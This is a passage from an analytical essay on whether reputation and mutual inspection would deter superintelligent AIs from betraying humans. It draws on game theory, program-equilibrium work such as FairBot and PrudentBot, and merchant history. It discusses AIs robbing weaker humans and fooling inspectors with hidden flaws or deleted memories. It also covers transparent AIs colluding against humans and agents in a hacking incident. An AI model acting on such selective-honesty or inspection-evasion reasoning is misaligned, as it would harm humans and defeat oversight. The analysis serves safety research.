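Suppose each worker produces 2 and needs a wage of 1, and the government has a discount factor of 0.9 and owes 1.11 on a loan. The government gains at least 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8 per worker by staying trustworthy instead of cheating. With one worker, it might default near the end of the game, but with two, it would lose at least 1.6 by defaulting, so it repays. For a superintelligence, the equivalent would be a lasting and profitable relationship with other agents that it would lose by betraying humans.

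In Cole and Kehoe's example, President Alan García of Peru limited payments on foreign debt to 10% of exports in 1985 and revoked the contracts of foreign oil companies. Capital flight accelerated, which Cole and Kehoe attribute to investors' fear that he would not respect property rights in general. This is their interpretation of a single case. The investors also had similar kinds of property in the same country, so they could easily see themselves as the next victims, unlike powerful parties watching the betrayal of someone much weaker.

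In the model, distrust spreads because people think the government might be a type that hates breaking any contract. Cole and Kehoe acknowledge that other kinds of uncertainty about types would not have this effect. But they consider it obvious that reputation would still support lending if at least one possible type strongly dislikes breaking both contracts, whatever other types exist.

It is less obvious when a selective type is likely. In the example with three hypotheses, the strong observer assigns a probability of 0.3 to the AI being faithful, but keeps dealing with it after it robs the weak. Most of the observer's trust rests on the AI's fear of retaliation, and the robbery is no evidence against that fear. If we remove the selective hypothesis and add its 0.5 to the faithful one, robbing the weak raises the probability of an opportunist from 0.20 to 0.83, as much as robbing an equal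 did.

Reputation is therefore general for observers who think an agent is either honest or dishonest, and closer to partial for those who think an agent's honesty depends on the other side's power. Superintelligences without a built-in aversion to cheating would probably consider selective honesty normal, because they would recognize it in themselves.

### Rules for judging conduct

Models of indirect reciprocity usually give each player a reputation of "good" or "bad", which changes according to a fixed rule, rather than a type that predicts their behaviour. Players help only those they consider good. The modellers then ask whether cooperation survives if players tend to copy the strategies that earn the most.

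The simplest rule is image scoring, under which helping is good and refusing is bad, whoever the recipient is. It has the same drawback as the gossip game in the previous section, since players lose their own good name by punishing. More complicated rules also take the recipient's reputation into account. Kessinger, Tarnita and Plotkin (2022), in *Evolution of social norms for moral judgment*, compare the four most common ones. All four call it good to help a good recipient and bad to refuse one, but they differ when the recipient is bad:

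| Rule | Helping a bad recipient | Refusing a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|
| **Image scoring** | good | bad |
| **Simple standing** | good | good |
| **Stern judging** | bad | good |
| **Shunning** | bad | bad |

Stern judging does very well if everyone shares the same opinion of each player. In the simulations in *Stern-Judging* (2006), this rule emerged however large the benefit of being helped was. Under it, every encounter has exactly one good move and one bad move, so a player can lose or restore its reputation in one move.

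In these models, the only way a player can harm another is by withholding help. A natural extension is to apply stern judging to robbery as well, so that harming a party in bad standing counts as good. How observers judge an AI that robs humans then depends on what they think of humans. If humans are in good standing, the robber falls into bad standing, and so does any AI that goes on helping it. But observers might believe that humans had broken promises to AIs or destroyed AIs that worked for them. They would then approve of the robbery and think less of a rival AI that kept helping humans.

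A third possibility is that humans have no standing, like a hen whose eggs the farmer takes. The models don't cover this case, because everyone in them who can give or receive help also has a reputation. A rule can protect humans only if observers treat them as parties it applies to.

Stern judging and simple standing are two of the "leading eight" rules, which Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa found in an exhaustive search. Some of the eight also depend on the reputation of the player being judged. If everyone agrees on everyone's reputation, a population that adopts any of the eight cooperates, and defectors can't take over. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) has since characterised all the stable rules for populations that agree on reputations, including cases with various kinds of error.

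Joint projects need stricter rules. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies groups whose members pay into a common pool, which is then multiplied and shared equally. It summarises the most robust rules as "all good, help; one bad, halt". A player in good standing contributes if all the others are good, and withholds if exactly one is bad. With three players and a pool that doubles, 656 combinations of rule and strategy sustained some cooperation. When the pool grew by only 10%, 128 of them still did, and all 128 followed this principle.

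If superintelligences worked together in this way, partners would have a practical reason to exclude a betrayer, because its presence would stop the whole project. But the betrayer would first have to be in bad standing with them. Under 12 of the 128 combinations, a population with too few players in good standing can also end up stuck with almost everyone in bad standing and hardly anyone cooperating.

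### When observers disagree

In the models so far, all players agree on who is good and who is bad. *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) lets each player keep its own list. A single mistake can then spread. Suppose everyone uses stern judging, and Ann wrongly thinks that Carl is bad. She refuses to help him and considers this right. Bob believes Carl is good, so he judges that Ann has wronged a good player. When Bob later refuses to help Ann, players who still think well of her conclude that Bob is bad, and eventually the labels are random.

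Hilbe and colleagues simulated populations of 50 in which help cost the giver 1 and was worth 5 to the recipient. Bystanders saw each interaction with a probability of 90%, and anyone who saw it misread it 5% of the time. Each of the leading eight competed separately against players who always help and players who always refuse. Their long-run shares included:

| Rule | Share using the rule | Share always refusing |
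|---|---|---|
| **Stern judging** | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| **Simple standing** | 0.5% | 99.4% |
| **Consistent standing** | 89.1% | 10.6% |

Consistent standing resembles stern judging, but requires two players in bad standing to help each other. It was the only one of the eight to do well against both kinds of rival, and even then the average cooperation rate rarely exceeded 65%.

Simple standing may be more robust than this result suggests. According to *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity* (2023), mathematical analysis has shown that simple standing can be evolutionarily stable when judgments are private and noisy, while stern judging is not. The findings are compatible because stability means that a rule can keep out rare newcomers once everyone uses it. In the simulations by Hilbe and colleagues, a population also had to return to cooperation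 after defectors took over. Simple standing is bad at this because it gives a good reputation to a defector that refuses to help another defector. With equal numbers of rule-followers, unconditional helpers and defectors, the rule-followers considered 31% of the defectors good.

Kessinger and colleagues model a case between full agreement and purely private opinion. Members of a gossip group share all their opinions, but different groups judge independently. Players act wrongly 2% of the time, and groups misjudge them 2% of the time. If everyone uses stern judging, the rate of cooperation falls from 0.93 with one group to 0.71 with two equal groups. It falls further with three or more, and cooperation becomes unstable once there are enough groups. With two groups, each considers 97% of its own members good but only 47% of the other group's. Under simple standing, a more forgiving rule, the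 figures are 96% and 90%.

Superintelligences would probably make fewer mistakes about who did what, and they could compare records. Hilbe and colleagues suggest that rules which fail under private information may sustain full cooperation if players share and discuss what they know. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues, 2023) found that replacing "good" and "bad" with a graded score is another remedy.

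Neither of these remedies settles a disagreement about values. Suppose all the AIs use stern judging, but only half of them think that humans have standing. If an AI robs humans, that half refuses to deal with it. The other half still considers the robber good, so it judges each refusal as a wrong and thinks less of the punishers. The two halves may agree on every fact and still end up distrusting each other, and punishing the robber now hurts the punisher's reputation, which it would not do if everyone agreed.

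The robber may stay with the half that approves of it. In the model by Kessinger and colleagues, cooperation recovers if players deal mostly with their own group, and under stern judging it can then survive with as many as five groups. Groups also tend to become more closed over time, unless dealing with outsiders is especially profitable. An AI that could do well within such a group would lose only the trade it might have had with the others.

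In another version of the model, players can switch to whichever group does better. If both groups use the same rule, the larger one grows until it includes everyone, because its members waste less help on players who don't return it. This suggests that a minority of AIs that sided with humans might come under pressure to adopt the majority's view. If most AIs sided with humans at the start, the minority that didn't might come under the same pressure.

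### What an observer with different goals needs to know

An observer can learn from a betrayal without sharing the betrayer's goals or caring about the victims. An AI that wants to prove theorems can learn from how an AI that wants to build factories treated humans, because it only needs to estimate how often each type of AI would act that way. The strong observer in the example updates on the robbery just as it would if it cared about humans, although it would be less willing to make sacrifices for them.

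An observer has to decide whether the AI was bound to respect anything the humans had. If humans built an AI and ran it for years without any contract, and the AI then took their land, some observers would call that a betrayal and others would say that it had never promised anything. Suppose an observer thinks that even an AI that keeps all its promises would take the land with probability 0.8, instead of 0.05. The probability that the AI is faithful then falls only from 0.30 to 0.26, so even a weak observer learns very little. An explicit agreement that other AIs could read and understand would make a betrayal much more informative.

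The observer must also decide whether it resembles the victims in the ways that mattered to the betrayer. Suppose it is strong now but sees a 10% chance that it will have fallen behind by the time the AI can betray it. Before the robbery, its chance of fair treatment was 0.9 × 76% + 0.1 × 28.5%, or about 71%, so it would have played the optional cap game. After the robbery, the chance is 0.9 × 68% + 0.1 × 2%, or about 62%, so the observer declines to play.

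Before the robbery, the observer would have played if its chance of falling behind was below about 20%, but afterwards it would play only if that chance was below 3%. This is the most favourable case for the reputation argument, because betraying a weak agent can frighten a strong one that isn't sure it will stay strong. Superintelligences might often be in that position if one of them could pull ahead through a single technical advance.

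However, power may not be what separates the agents the AI would betray from those it wouldn't. The AI might have robbed humans because they think slowly, because they are biological, or because they couldn't prove that they would keep their own promises. An observer that differs from humans in all these ways has less to fear if any of these explanations is right. If it can't tell which one is right, it can estimate the chance that it is among the agents the AI would betray, and treat that chance like the 10% chance of falling behind.

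### Betrayal read as competence

Some observers might think more highly of an AI for having robbed humans. They may believe that any capable agent would take property its owner can't defend, and wonder what is wrong with an AI that doesn't. The robbery also shows that the AI could plan and carry out a takeover.

Aggression benefits the monopolist for the same reason in Kreps and Wilson's chain-store game. When it fights, later competitors think it more likely to be strong, so they stay out of its market. Other agents might similarly be more willing to yield to an AI that had crushed humanity. Its reputation would then add to its gain from the betrayal instead of offsetting it.

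But the observers may have reputations of their own to protect. Kreps and Wilson also analyse a version in which neither side knows whether the other is strong, and a single competitor can enter repeatedly. In their solution, which resembles a game of chicken, both sides keep fighting at a loss, each with a small chance of giving in at every stage. They hold out because the first to give in reveals its weakness and loses the benefit of its reputation for the rest of the game. An AI that seized human territory might therefore face resistance from rivals that wanted to look tough, whether or not they cared how it had treated humans.

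An observer considering trade has to weigh the AI's competence against its danger. Suppose the robbery convinces a strong observer that the AI is a more capable partner, so that mutual cooperation in the optional game is worth 4 instead of 3. The chance of fair treatment has dropped from 76% to 68%, but the expected payoff from dealing with the AI has risen from about 2.3 to 2.7. Declining still gives 2, so the observer is now more willing to deal. However, the same competence also makes the AI more likely to outgrow the observer. If the observer puts the chance of that at 10%, its expected payoff is about 2.5 and it still deals, but at 30% the expected payoff falls to about 1.9 and it declines.

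## Formal models of agents that can inspect, copy and alter minds

In the models so far, an observer has to infer an agent's character from its conduct. Suppose the observer could instead read the agent's decision procedure, meaning the program or neural network that turns what the agent perceives into actions. The agent's record would then tell the observer little more, because past conduct matters mainly as evidence about that procedure.

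In mutual inspection, two agents examine each other's code or internal workings to predict each other's behaviour. Game theorists model this with programs that read each other's source code.

### Programs that read each other

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) describes a game in which players submit computer programs instead of choosing moves, and each program can read the others before it acts. One program compares its own text with its opponent's, cooperates if they are identical, and otherwise defects. Suppose Bill and Rose play the cap game once and both submit this program. Each gets 3. If Bill submits anything else, Rose's program defects and he gets at most 1. Neither can gain by switching programs, so the pair is a "program equilibrium". Bill and Rose cooperate even though they will never meet again and nobody else is watching.

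Tennenholtz also proves a counterpart of the folk theorem that holds for any number of players and needs only one round. As in repeated games, programs that protect humans could be in equilibrium, and so could programs that divide up what humans own. The theorem guarantees nothing to a party that has no program in the game.

Cooperation is fragile when a program compares texts and cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) describes how adding an irrelevant comment to one copy makes the other defect against it.

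A more flexible program could run its opponent's code and copy whatever the opponent does. But if the opponent does the same, the two simulate each other forever. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, by Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, studies programs that work by simulation. As the mathematician Lionel Levine explains in *Math for AI safety* (2026), such a program can avoid the loop by occasionally acting without simulating. Suppose it cooperates without simulating 5% of the time and otherwise copies its opponent. Two of these programs always cooperate, because the chain of simulations eventually reaches one that cooperates without simulating, and all the others copy it. An opponent that always defects gets 5 in 5% of cases and 1 in the rest, an average of 1.2, which is well below the 3 from mutual cooperation.

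### How two FairBots come to cooperate

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) presents FairBot, a program that uses proofs instead of simulations to predict what its opponent will do. FairBot searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. The proofs are in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms about whole numbers. Logicians can encode programs and proofs as numbers, so PA can express statements about what a program does and about what PA can prove. As long as PA proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

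Barasz and colleagues show that two FairBots cooperate with each other, a result they credit to Vladimir Slepnev. This isn't obvious, because each FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. The proof uses Löb's theorem, which states that if PA proves □*P* → *P*, then PA proves *P*, where □*P* means "PA has a proof of *P*".

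Let *A* be "Bill's FairBot cooperates with Rose's" and *B* be "Rose's FairBot cooperates with Bill's". The argument runs as follows:

1. If PA has a proof of *A*, Rose's FairBot finds it and cooperates. PA can verify this from the code, so it proves □*A* → *B*. In the same way, it proves □*B* → *A*.
2. PA therefore proves that if it has proofs of both *A* and *B*, then both are true.
3. Anyone with a proof of "*A* and *B*" can extract a proof of each half. So PA proves □(*A* and *B*) → (*A* and *B*).
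4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "*A* and *B*".
5. Since the proof exists, each FairBot finds the half it is looking for and cooperates.

Step 4 can seem to get a proof from nothing. The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself. Here that sentence, *S*, is "if PA has a proof of *S*, then *P*", where *P* stands for "*A* and *B*".

1. Suppose PA has a proof of *S*. PA can also verify that this proof exists, and combining the two gives a proof of *P*. So PA proves □*S* → □*P*.
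2. PA already proves □*P* → *P*, so it also proves □*S* → *P*.
3. That is exactly what *S* states, so PA has now proved *S*.
4. PA can verify that it has proved *S*, so it proves □*S*, and therefore *P*.

Two FairBots cooperate without either having to commit first. They don't have to be copies of each other, and Barasz and colleagues point out that they can even be written in different programming languages.

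A real program can't search for proofs forever. Critch analysed a version that checks only proofs up to some length *k*, and two copies still cooperate if *k* is large enough. Levine lists the required size of *k* as an open problem. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues have since checked the cooperation result with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs (*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, 2026).

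Small changes to the rule can reverse the outcome. Two copies of a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect end up defecting against each other, even though this rule sounds more generous than FairBot's. The proof is the same argument with "cooperate" and "defect" swapped. Duclaux and colleagues also proved that the limited-search version of FairBot defects against this program while the program cooperates, which resolves a problem left open in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022). Agents that can read each other therefore don't necessarily do well by presuming good faith.

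### What PrudentBot adds

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, so it gets a payoff of 3 when it could have got 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a mistake. Their improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it and would defect against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

PrudentBot needs a slightly stronger system for the proof about DefectBot: PA plus an axiom that PA is consistent. FairBot defects against DefectBot because PA contains no proof of the false statement that DefectBot cooperates, but PA cannot itself prove that no such proof exists. With the added axiom, PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with other PrudentBots, defects against CooperateBot, and is never exploited.

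Barasz and colleagues defend PrudentBot's defection against CooperateBot with the example of a cold. A virus could in principle mutate and make its host much sicker, but it is very unlikely to. One could describe this as unconditional cooperation, yet nobody thinks the host should infect friends in return. Barasz and colleagues add that one might well negotiate with a virus that could predict its host's behaviour and mutate accordingly.

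Humans might be in the position of the virus. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare the kind of AI they expect to a used-car salesman who is honest with mechanics and cheats customers who look gullible. If humans can't tell a treacherous young AI from a faithful one, they might release either one, and PrudentBot would treat them as it treats CooperateBot.

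This weakens the reputation argument. PrudentBot betrays gullible agents whenever it can, but FairBots and other PrudentBots can prove that it will cooperate with them, so they keep dealing with it no matter how many CooperateBots it has betrayed. The observer in the previous section could only guess that an AI was selective, but here the AI can prove that it will treat the observer well.

Observers could still choose to punish it. As Barasz and colleagues note, one can write a program that rewards or punishes others for any feature of their code. Imagine a GuardBot that cooperates only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it and also with CooperateBot. Löb's theorem still leads two GuardBots to cooperate, and a GuardBot also cooperates with a FairBot, but a GuardBot and a PrudentBot defect against each other. In the cap game, the program in each row gets:

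| | CooperateBot | FairBot | PrudentBot | GuardBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FairBot** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **PrudentBot** | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| **GuardBot** | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

Compared with FairBot, PrudentBot gains 2 whenever it meets a CooperateBot and loses 2 whenever it meets a GuardBot, so it does better if it meets more CooperateBots than GuardBots. But GuardBot also gives up 2 whenever it meets a PrudentBot, only to protect a third party. Inspection lets observers identify whom to punish but doesn't give them a reason to do it. Barasz and colleagues discuss two odd examples of programs that judge others by how they treat third parties, and doubt that these would arise naturally.

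### Legible minds and jointly built AIs

A superintelligence is unlikely to be a short program with a simple logical rule. If its mind was too complicated for others to read, it might redesign itself, or at least the part that makes its decisions, in a form they could check. Levine notes that two AIs can behave identically even if one is much more legible, so a redesign need not reduce the AI's abilities. The others would still have to check that the new design was really in control and that the old one had no way to regain it.

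Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that two superintelligences could instead supervise the construction of a third AI that both trust. They would hand it power in small steps until it could carry out the deal itself. Small steps presumably limit the temptation to back out, since a party that stops partway could gain at most one step's worth of power. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to two rulers who seal an alliance by marrying and having a child, but note that the rulers can't design the child.

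The jointly built AI would have no track record. Its builders would still trust it, perhaps more than any agent they had dealt with before, because they knew how they had made it. If superintelligences can build such an AI, their past betrayals need not prevent them from making deals, even with each other.

### Can agents really read each other?

All of this assumes that inspection works. When LaVictoire, one of FairBot's inventors, announced the result online, a reader replied that people rarely have reliable access to a stranger's source code, and that most real cooperation therefore depends on kinship, repetition or reputation. Barasz and colleagues concede that the perfectly reliable exchange of source code is an artificial feature of their model.

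Today's AIs are neural networks, which humans can't read well. According to Levine, even the engineers who design them often can't follow their reasoning except through the chain of thought, the text a model writes while working on a problem. Investigators relied on this text after AI agents hacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, but newer models can increasingly reason without writing anything down. Duclaux and colleagues expect interpretability research to help other agents predict a network's behaviour, but they stress that their own toy programs are far from large language models.

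This is mostly evidence about human readers and about AIs that nobody designed to be legible. Superintelligences may be much better readers, and they could redesign themselves. An incomplete reading might also be enough. Duclaux and colleagues tested this in a prisoner's dilemma among eight simple programs, each given only partial information about which program it faced. A program cooperated if it assigned a high enough probability to facing an opponent it would cooperate with if it knew for certain which one it faced. The modellers varied this threshold and the transparency, meaning the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the information removed.

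In one version, in which the information reflected how the programs behaved, the results were:

| Required probability | Transparency at which full cooperation became possible |
|---|---|
| **50%** | 14% |
| **80%** | 48% |
| **100%** | 100% |

When the required probability was 80%, a transparency of 47% produced only mutual defection. At 48%, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every simulated population reached it. These figures depend on an assumption about an unsolved problem in logic. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still produced full cooperation, but without a single threshold. Superintelligences with much to lose might demand near certainty, and partial inspection would then help them less.

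Language models can already read small programs quite well. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model was right 84% of the time even when the names in the code were random strings. In another experiment, language models wrote the programs themselves and could revise them after each match. The programs analysed their opponent's code most in the first match and later relied much more on the history of play, though they could still read the code.

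Agents that can inspect each other may still rely on records of past behavior, particularly when these are easier to use than inspection. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models soon settled on simple strategies that reacted to the opponent's earlier moves. The models wrote programs far simpler than themselves, and nobody inspected the models. Inspecting a program could accurately show how it would play the current match without revealing that the model planned to replace it before the next one.

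### Hidden flaws and exposed secrets

An AI that wanted to cheat could plant a flaw that inspection would miss. Duclaux and colleagues formalise this by saying that a player has undetectable deviations if it can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the opponent but acts differently. They prove that if both players have undetectable deviations and choose their programs without randomising, programs that read each other can reach only the equilibria of the original game. In the one-round prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is mutual defection.

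Testing an AI's behaviour has the same weakness. An AI tested in a thousand situations can still behave differently in any other situation, if it can tell them apart. The most important situation for humans is one in which the AI has overwhelming power over them. Testers can't safely recreate that situation, and a simulation of it works only if the AI can't tell that it is simulated.

Superintelligences could respond by trusting only designs simple enough to check completely, or by building the third AI together so that neither could tamper with it unnoticed. Either approach would make hidden flaws harder to plant, but a more capable AI might still fool a less capable inspector. Humans are in the weakest position. A young AI could offer them tools for reading its mind, but Yudkowsky and Soares point out that humans couldn't tell whether the tools worked. An AI clever enough to design good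 safeguards could also design ones that are easy to bypass.

The other danger is that an agent exposes itself by opening its mind. This isn't always a problem, since everyone can read FairBot and still nobody can exploit it. But a real agent has more to hide, and a reader might learn the worst terms it would accept or where its defences are weak. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* describes a partial remedy, in which programs disclose private information only on certain conditions. An agent might open its mind only to agents that provably won't misuse what they see. A neutral machine could also read both agents and reveal only whether they would keep the deal, but this brings back the problem of building a third AI that both trust.

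Even if agents can inspect each other perfectly, they still have to settle how to divide the gains from a deal. Barasz and colleagues leave open what programs like FairBot should do in games with several good outcomes, and they expect further difficulties when three or more agents bargain as coalitions.

### What inspection does to the claim

Suppose that the strong observer from the previous section can also inspect the AI, to find out whether it is an opportunist. The inspection gives the wrong answer 10% or 1% of the time, whatever the AI has done before. If the AI passes, the observer's estimates of its chance of fair treatment are:

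| | No inspection | Passes, 10% error | Passes, 1% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No betrayal** | 76% | 92% | 95% |
| **Robbed a weak party** | 68% | 91% | 95% |
| **Betrayed an equal** | 16% | 61% | 90% |

After an inspection with a 10% error rate, a robbery of the weak lowers the estimate by only about one percentage point. Betraying an equal leaves it at 61%, below the two thirds that the observer requires in the optional cap game, so the AI still loses the deal. With a 1% error rate, the observer deals with the AI even after it has betrayed an equal. Good inspection therefore makes past betrayals nearly irrelevant, starting with betrayals of the weak. Yudkowsky and Soares use inspection against the reputation argument for roughly this reason.

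Inspection can also let observers avoid an AI before it has betrayed anyone. An AI with a clean record that fails the less accurate inspection has only a 29% chance of treating the observer fairly, so the observer refuses to deal with it. An AI would then have to be trustworthy, not just look trustworthy, to keep its trading partners. This could help humans if the observers cared how an AI treats the weak, perhaps because they feared becoming weak themselves. They would reject a selective AI while humans were still alive, rather than after a robbery exposed it.

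But the AI could tailor itself to what the inspectors wanted. If they worried only about falling somewhat behind in ability, it could bind itself to be fair to any AI above some modest level of ability. It could then rob humans and still pass every inspection. Only inspectors that insisted on fairness to parties as weak as humans would prevent this.

Reading minds could also help observers learn of past betrayals. An AI that had killed every witness might still remember what it did, and a thorough inspector could find the memory. The AI could delete the memory first, although the gap might look suspicious.

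Finally, inspection could make it easier for AIs to rob humans together, because each AI would have less reason to fear that its partners would cheat it of its share. Levine warns that mutually transparent agents might collude against humans in ways that humans could neither match nor detect. Duclaux and colleagues treat the cooperation in their experiments as a model of this kind of collusion.

### Whose record is it?

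When inspection fails, observers still need records of past behavior, which are useful only if they can match them to the agent they are dealing with. A superintelligence might be able to make this harder by changing its name, copying itself, or editing its own mind.

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed communities in which a betrayer can return under a new name for free. They found that a community can still sustain a good deal of cooperation if newcomers are treated poorly until they earn a good reputation. In a large population where players sometimes make mistakes, no other arrangement sustains much more cooperation. Honest newcomers are treated poorly too, because nobody can tell them apart from returning cheats.

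Suppose a betrayer returns under a new name in the next round and pays these dues at once. To deter a betrayal that gains 2 at a discount factor of 0.9, the dues must be at least 2/0.9, or about 2.2. To deter an AI from taking a prize of 50 at a discount factor of 0.99, they must be at least about 50.5. Every honest new AI would then have to give up that much before anyone traded with it on normal terms. Friedman and Resnick also discuss entry fees and free identifiers that each player can get only once.

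A superintelligence that owned half the factories on a planet could hardly pass as a newcomer. It might find it easier to create a separate agent to carry out the betrayal, then deny any connection to that agent.

Copies have the opposite problem, because one copy's conduct is evidence about all the others. Suppose one copy of an AI betrays an equal, and an observer is about to deal with another copy. If the observer is certain that both have the same character, its estimated chance of fair treatment falls from 76% to 16%. If it thinks the copies may have diverged, the estimate falls less, but it still drops below two thirds if the chance of a shared character is above about 16%. An AI with a thousand copies could therefore lose a thousand trading relationships because of one betrayal.

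Whether this deters a copy depends on what it wants. A copy that shares a goal with all the others counts their losses as its own, but one that cares only about its own success may take the gain and leave the others with the losses. There is some evidence of AI agents putting a group first. Duclaux and colleagues cite reports that agents in the Hugging Face incident ended their own runs to get information for others.

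An AI's good record means less if someone has retrained it since, and a betrayer can claim that it has reformed. Observers can verify that claim if they can inspect the AI, but this may make betrayal more attractive. An AI could rob humans, edit itself to be provably trustworthy, and then trade with everyone else while keeping what it took. Observers could prevent this only by refusing to deal with an AI they knew to be reliable, or by making it return the proceeds first. Either way, they would have to make a sacrifice or take a risk over a crime against someone else.

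A superintelligence might also disown promises it made when it was weaker. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a weak AI can sincerely promise something without binding the superintelligence it becomes, much as most adults don't feel bound by promises they made at age four. If other advanced agents accepted this excuse, they wouldn't treat the broken promise to humans as a betrayal.

Observers who accept that an AI's later self isn't bound by its earlier promises can't rely on promises from any AI that is still growing. An AI that expects to become more capable, and wants to trade in the meantime, has a reason to convince others that its later self will keep its promises. Breaking its early promise to humans would make that harder. This argument is weaker if the AI has stopped growing by the time it betrays humans, or no longer needs partners who can't inspect it. It also fails if observers think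 the AI would disown only its promises to weaker agents.

### Reputation records designed for AI agents

Engineers have begun to design reputation records for today's AI agents that sell services to each other and to people. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes one for agents that write and check software. Each completed job produces an entry that lists the agent, the task, how and how rigorously the result was checked, the outcome and the time, with a field for later disputes and penalties. A blockchain, a shared ledger that no single participant controls, stores cryptographic fingerprints of the entries so that nobody can alter or delete an entry unnoticed.

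The system keeps a separate card for each type of work. In one example, an agent has completed 500 debugging jobs with a 92% success rate, measured by automated tests. A newer agent has completed only 50 debugging jobs, but also 30 security audits with an 85% success rate, judged by human experts. For an audit of software that handles $10 million, the system favours the newer agent, because skill at debugging is weak evidence of skill at auditing.

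This design deliberately keeps reputation partial. That makes sense for skills, but a betrayal in one kind of work might not change an agent's cards for other kinds. A system meant to deter betrayal in general would need an entry that every trading partner sees, and someone would have to decide that the entry should cover mistreating humans.

Chishti and colleagues also require agents to put up collateral, which they lose for poor work or misconduct. Collateral can deter an agent that doesn't care about its reputation, and it makes starting over under a new identity costly. But the collateral has to be worth at least as much as the agent could gain by cheating, and no AI is likely to put up enough to cover everything humans own. Whoever held the collateral would also need the power to keep it from a superintelligence.

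Agents might learn to pass the proposal's checks without doing good work, or collude with those who carry them out. Chishti and colleagues leave both problems open, along with how a newcomer should earn its first good entries. They present the system as a concept, with no experiments or data from actual use, so it provides no evidence yet about whether such records make AI agents behave better.

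## The record of merchants, lenders and online sellers

Reputation records for AI agents are still mostly proposals, but people have relied on such records for centuries. Merchants who shipped goods overseas, investors who lent to foreign governments and buyers on auction sites all had to trust someone they couldn't easily punish, but they could learn something about how that party had treated others. The parties were also roughly equal in strength. Reputation should work well under these conditions, so evidence that betrayers suffered little even here would seriously weaken the reputation argument.

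### Why merchants refused to hire a cheat

The Maghribi traders were Jewish merchants from the Muslim west, mainly North Africa, who traded across the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century. A merchant in Fustat, now part of Cairo, might send goods to Palermo in Sicily for a trader there to sell as his agent. The merchant couldn't see what price the agent got, so the agent could report a lower one and keep the difference.

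The economic historian Avner Greif thinks that courts were of little use against this. In *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* (1989), he argued that the traders relied on a "coalition" instead. By his definition, members hired only other members as agents, and never one who had cheated a member. They didn't hold it against an agent if he cheated someone who was himself a known cheat. Edwards and Ogilvie (2008) quote this definition in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital* before criticizing it.

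Greif (2012), in *The Maghribi traders*, explains why a merchant would turn down a capable agent who had cheated somebody else, without appealing to loyalty or outrage. In his model, all agents are equally inclined to cheat, so merchants learn nothing about an agent's character from a past theft. They avoid a known cheat because he has less to lose by cheating again.

Suppose an agent can steal goods worth 20 and has a discount factor of 0.9 per year. His post has a 10% chance each year of ending for reasons beyond anyone's control, such as a shift in trade routes, but if his record is clean he finds another at once. If the job pays him *w* a year more than he could earn otherwise, staying honest is worth *w*/(1 − 0.9), or 10*w*, so he is honest if *w* is at least 2.

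Nobody else will hire a known cheat, so he multiplies next year's pay by 0.9 for time and by another 0.9 for the risk of losing his only post. Honesty is worth *w*/(1 − 0.81) to him, so he stays honest only if *w* is at least 3.8. A merchant therefore saves 1.8 a year by hiring someone with a clean record. That saving is reason enough to refuse the cheat, so other merchants don't have to punish anyone who breaks the boycott.

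This works only if merchants expect each other to refuse to hire a cheat. If they all expected him to find work elsewhere, he would have as much to lose from cheating again as any other agent, and a wage of 2 would keep him honest. Greif calls the first expectation "collectivist" and the second "individualistic". Either expectation can sustain itself, like the competing equilibria in the formal models.

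Greif's mechanism strengthens the reputation argument at a weak point. A strong observer may keep dealing with an AI that robs only the weak, because the AI behaves well toward the strong to avoid what it would lose by cheating them. But if other observers are about to drop the AI, it has less to lose by cheating this one, which then has a reason to drop it too. This holds even if the observer learns nothing about the AI's values and doesn't care about the victims. However, if no observer expects the others to react, none has this reason.

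Under the definition, members of the coalition boycotted an agent who had cheated a member, but they didn't have to do anything about an agent who had cheated an outsider.

### What the traders' letters show

Almost everything historians know about the Maghribi traders comes from the Cairo Geniza, a synagogue storeroom for discarded writings that might contain the name of God. The historian Moshe Gil published 818 documents relating to the traders, most of them letters between merchants and agents. Greif and his critics disagree about what these letters show, and much of their argument is over five cases.

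In one case, people accused Abūn ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem, of embezzling a Maghribi elder's money. Abūn complained that a former associate was ashamed to receive his letters, and wrote elsewhere that nobody in those lands would go into partnership with him. According to a dissertation by the historian Jessica Goldberg, which Greif quotes, he cleared his name but had little success in keeping or extending his network. Traders he hadn't harmed had evidently heard the accusation and acted on it.

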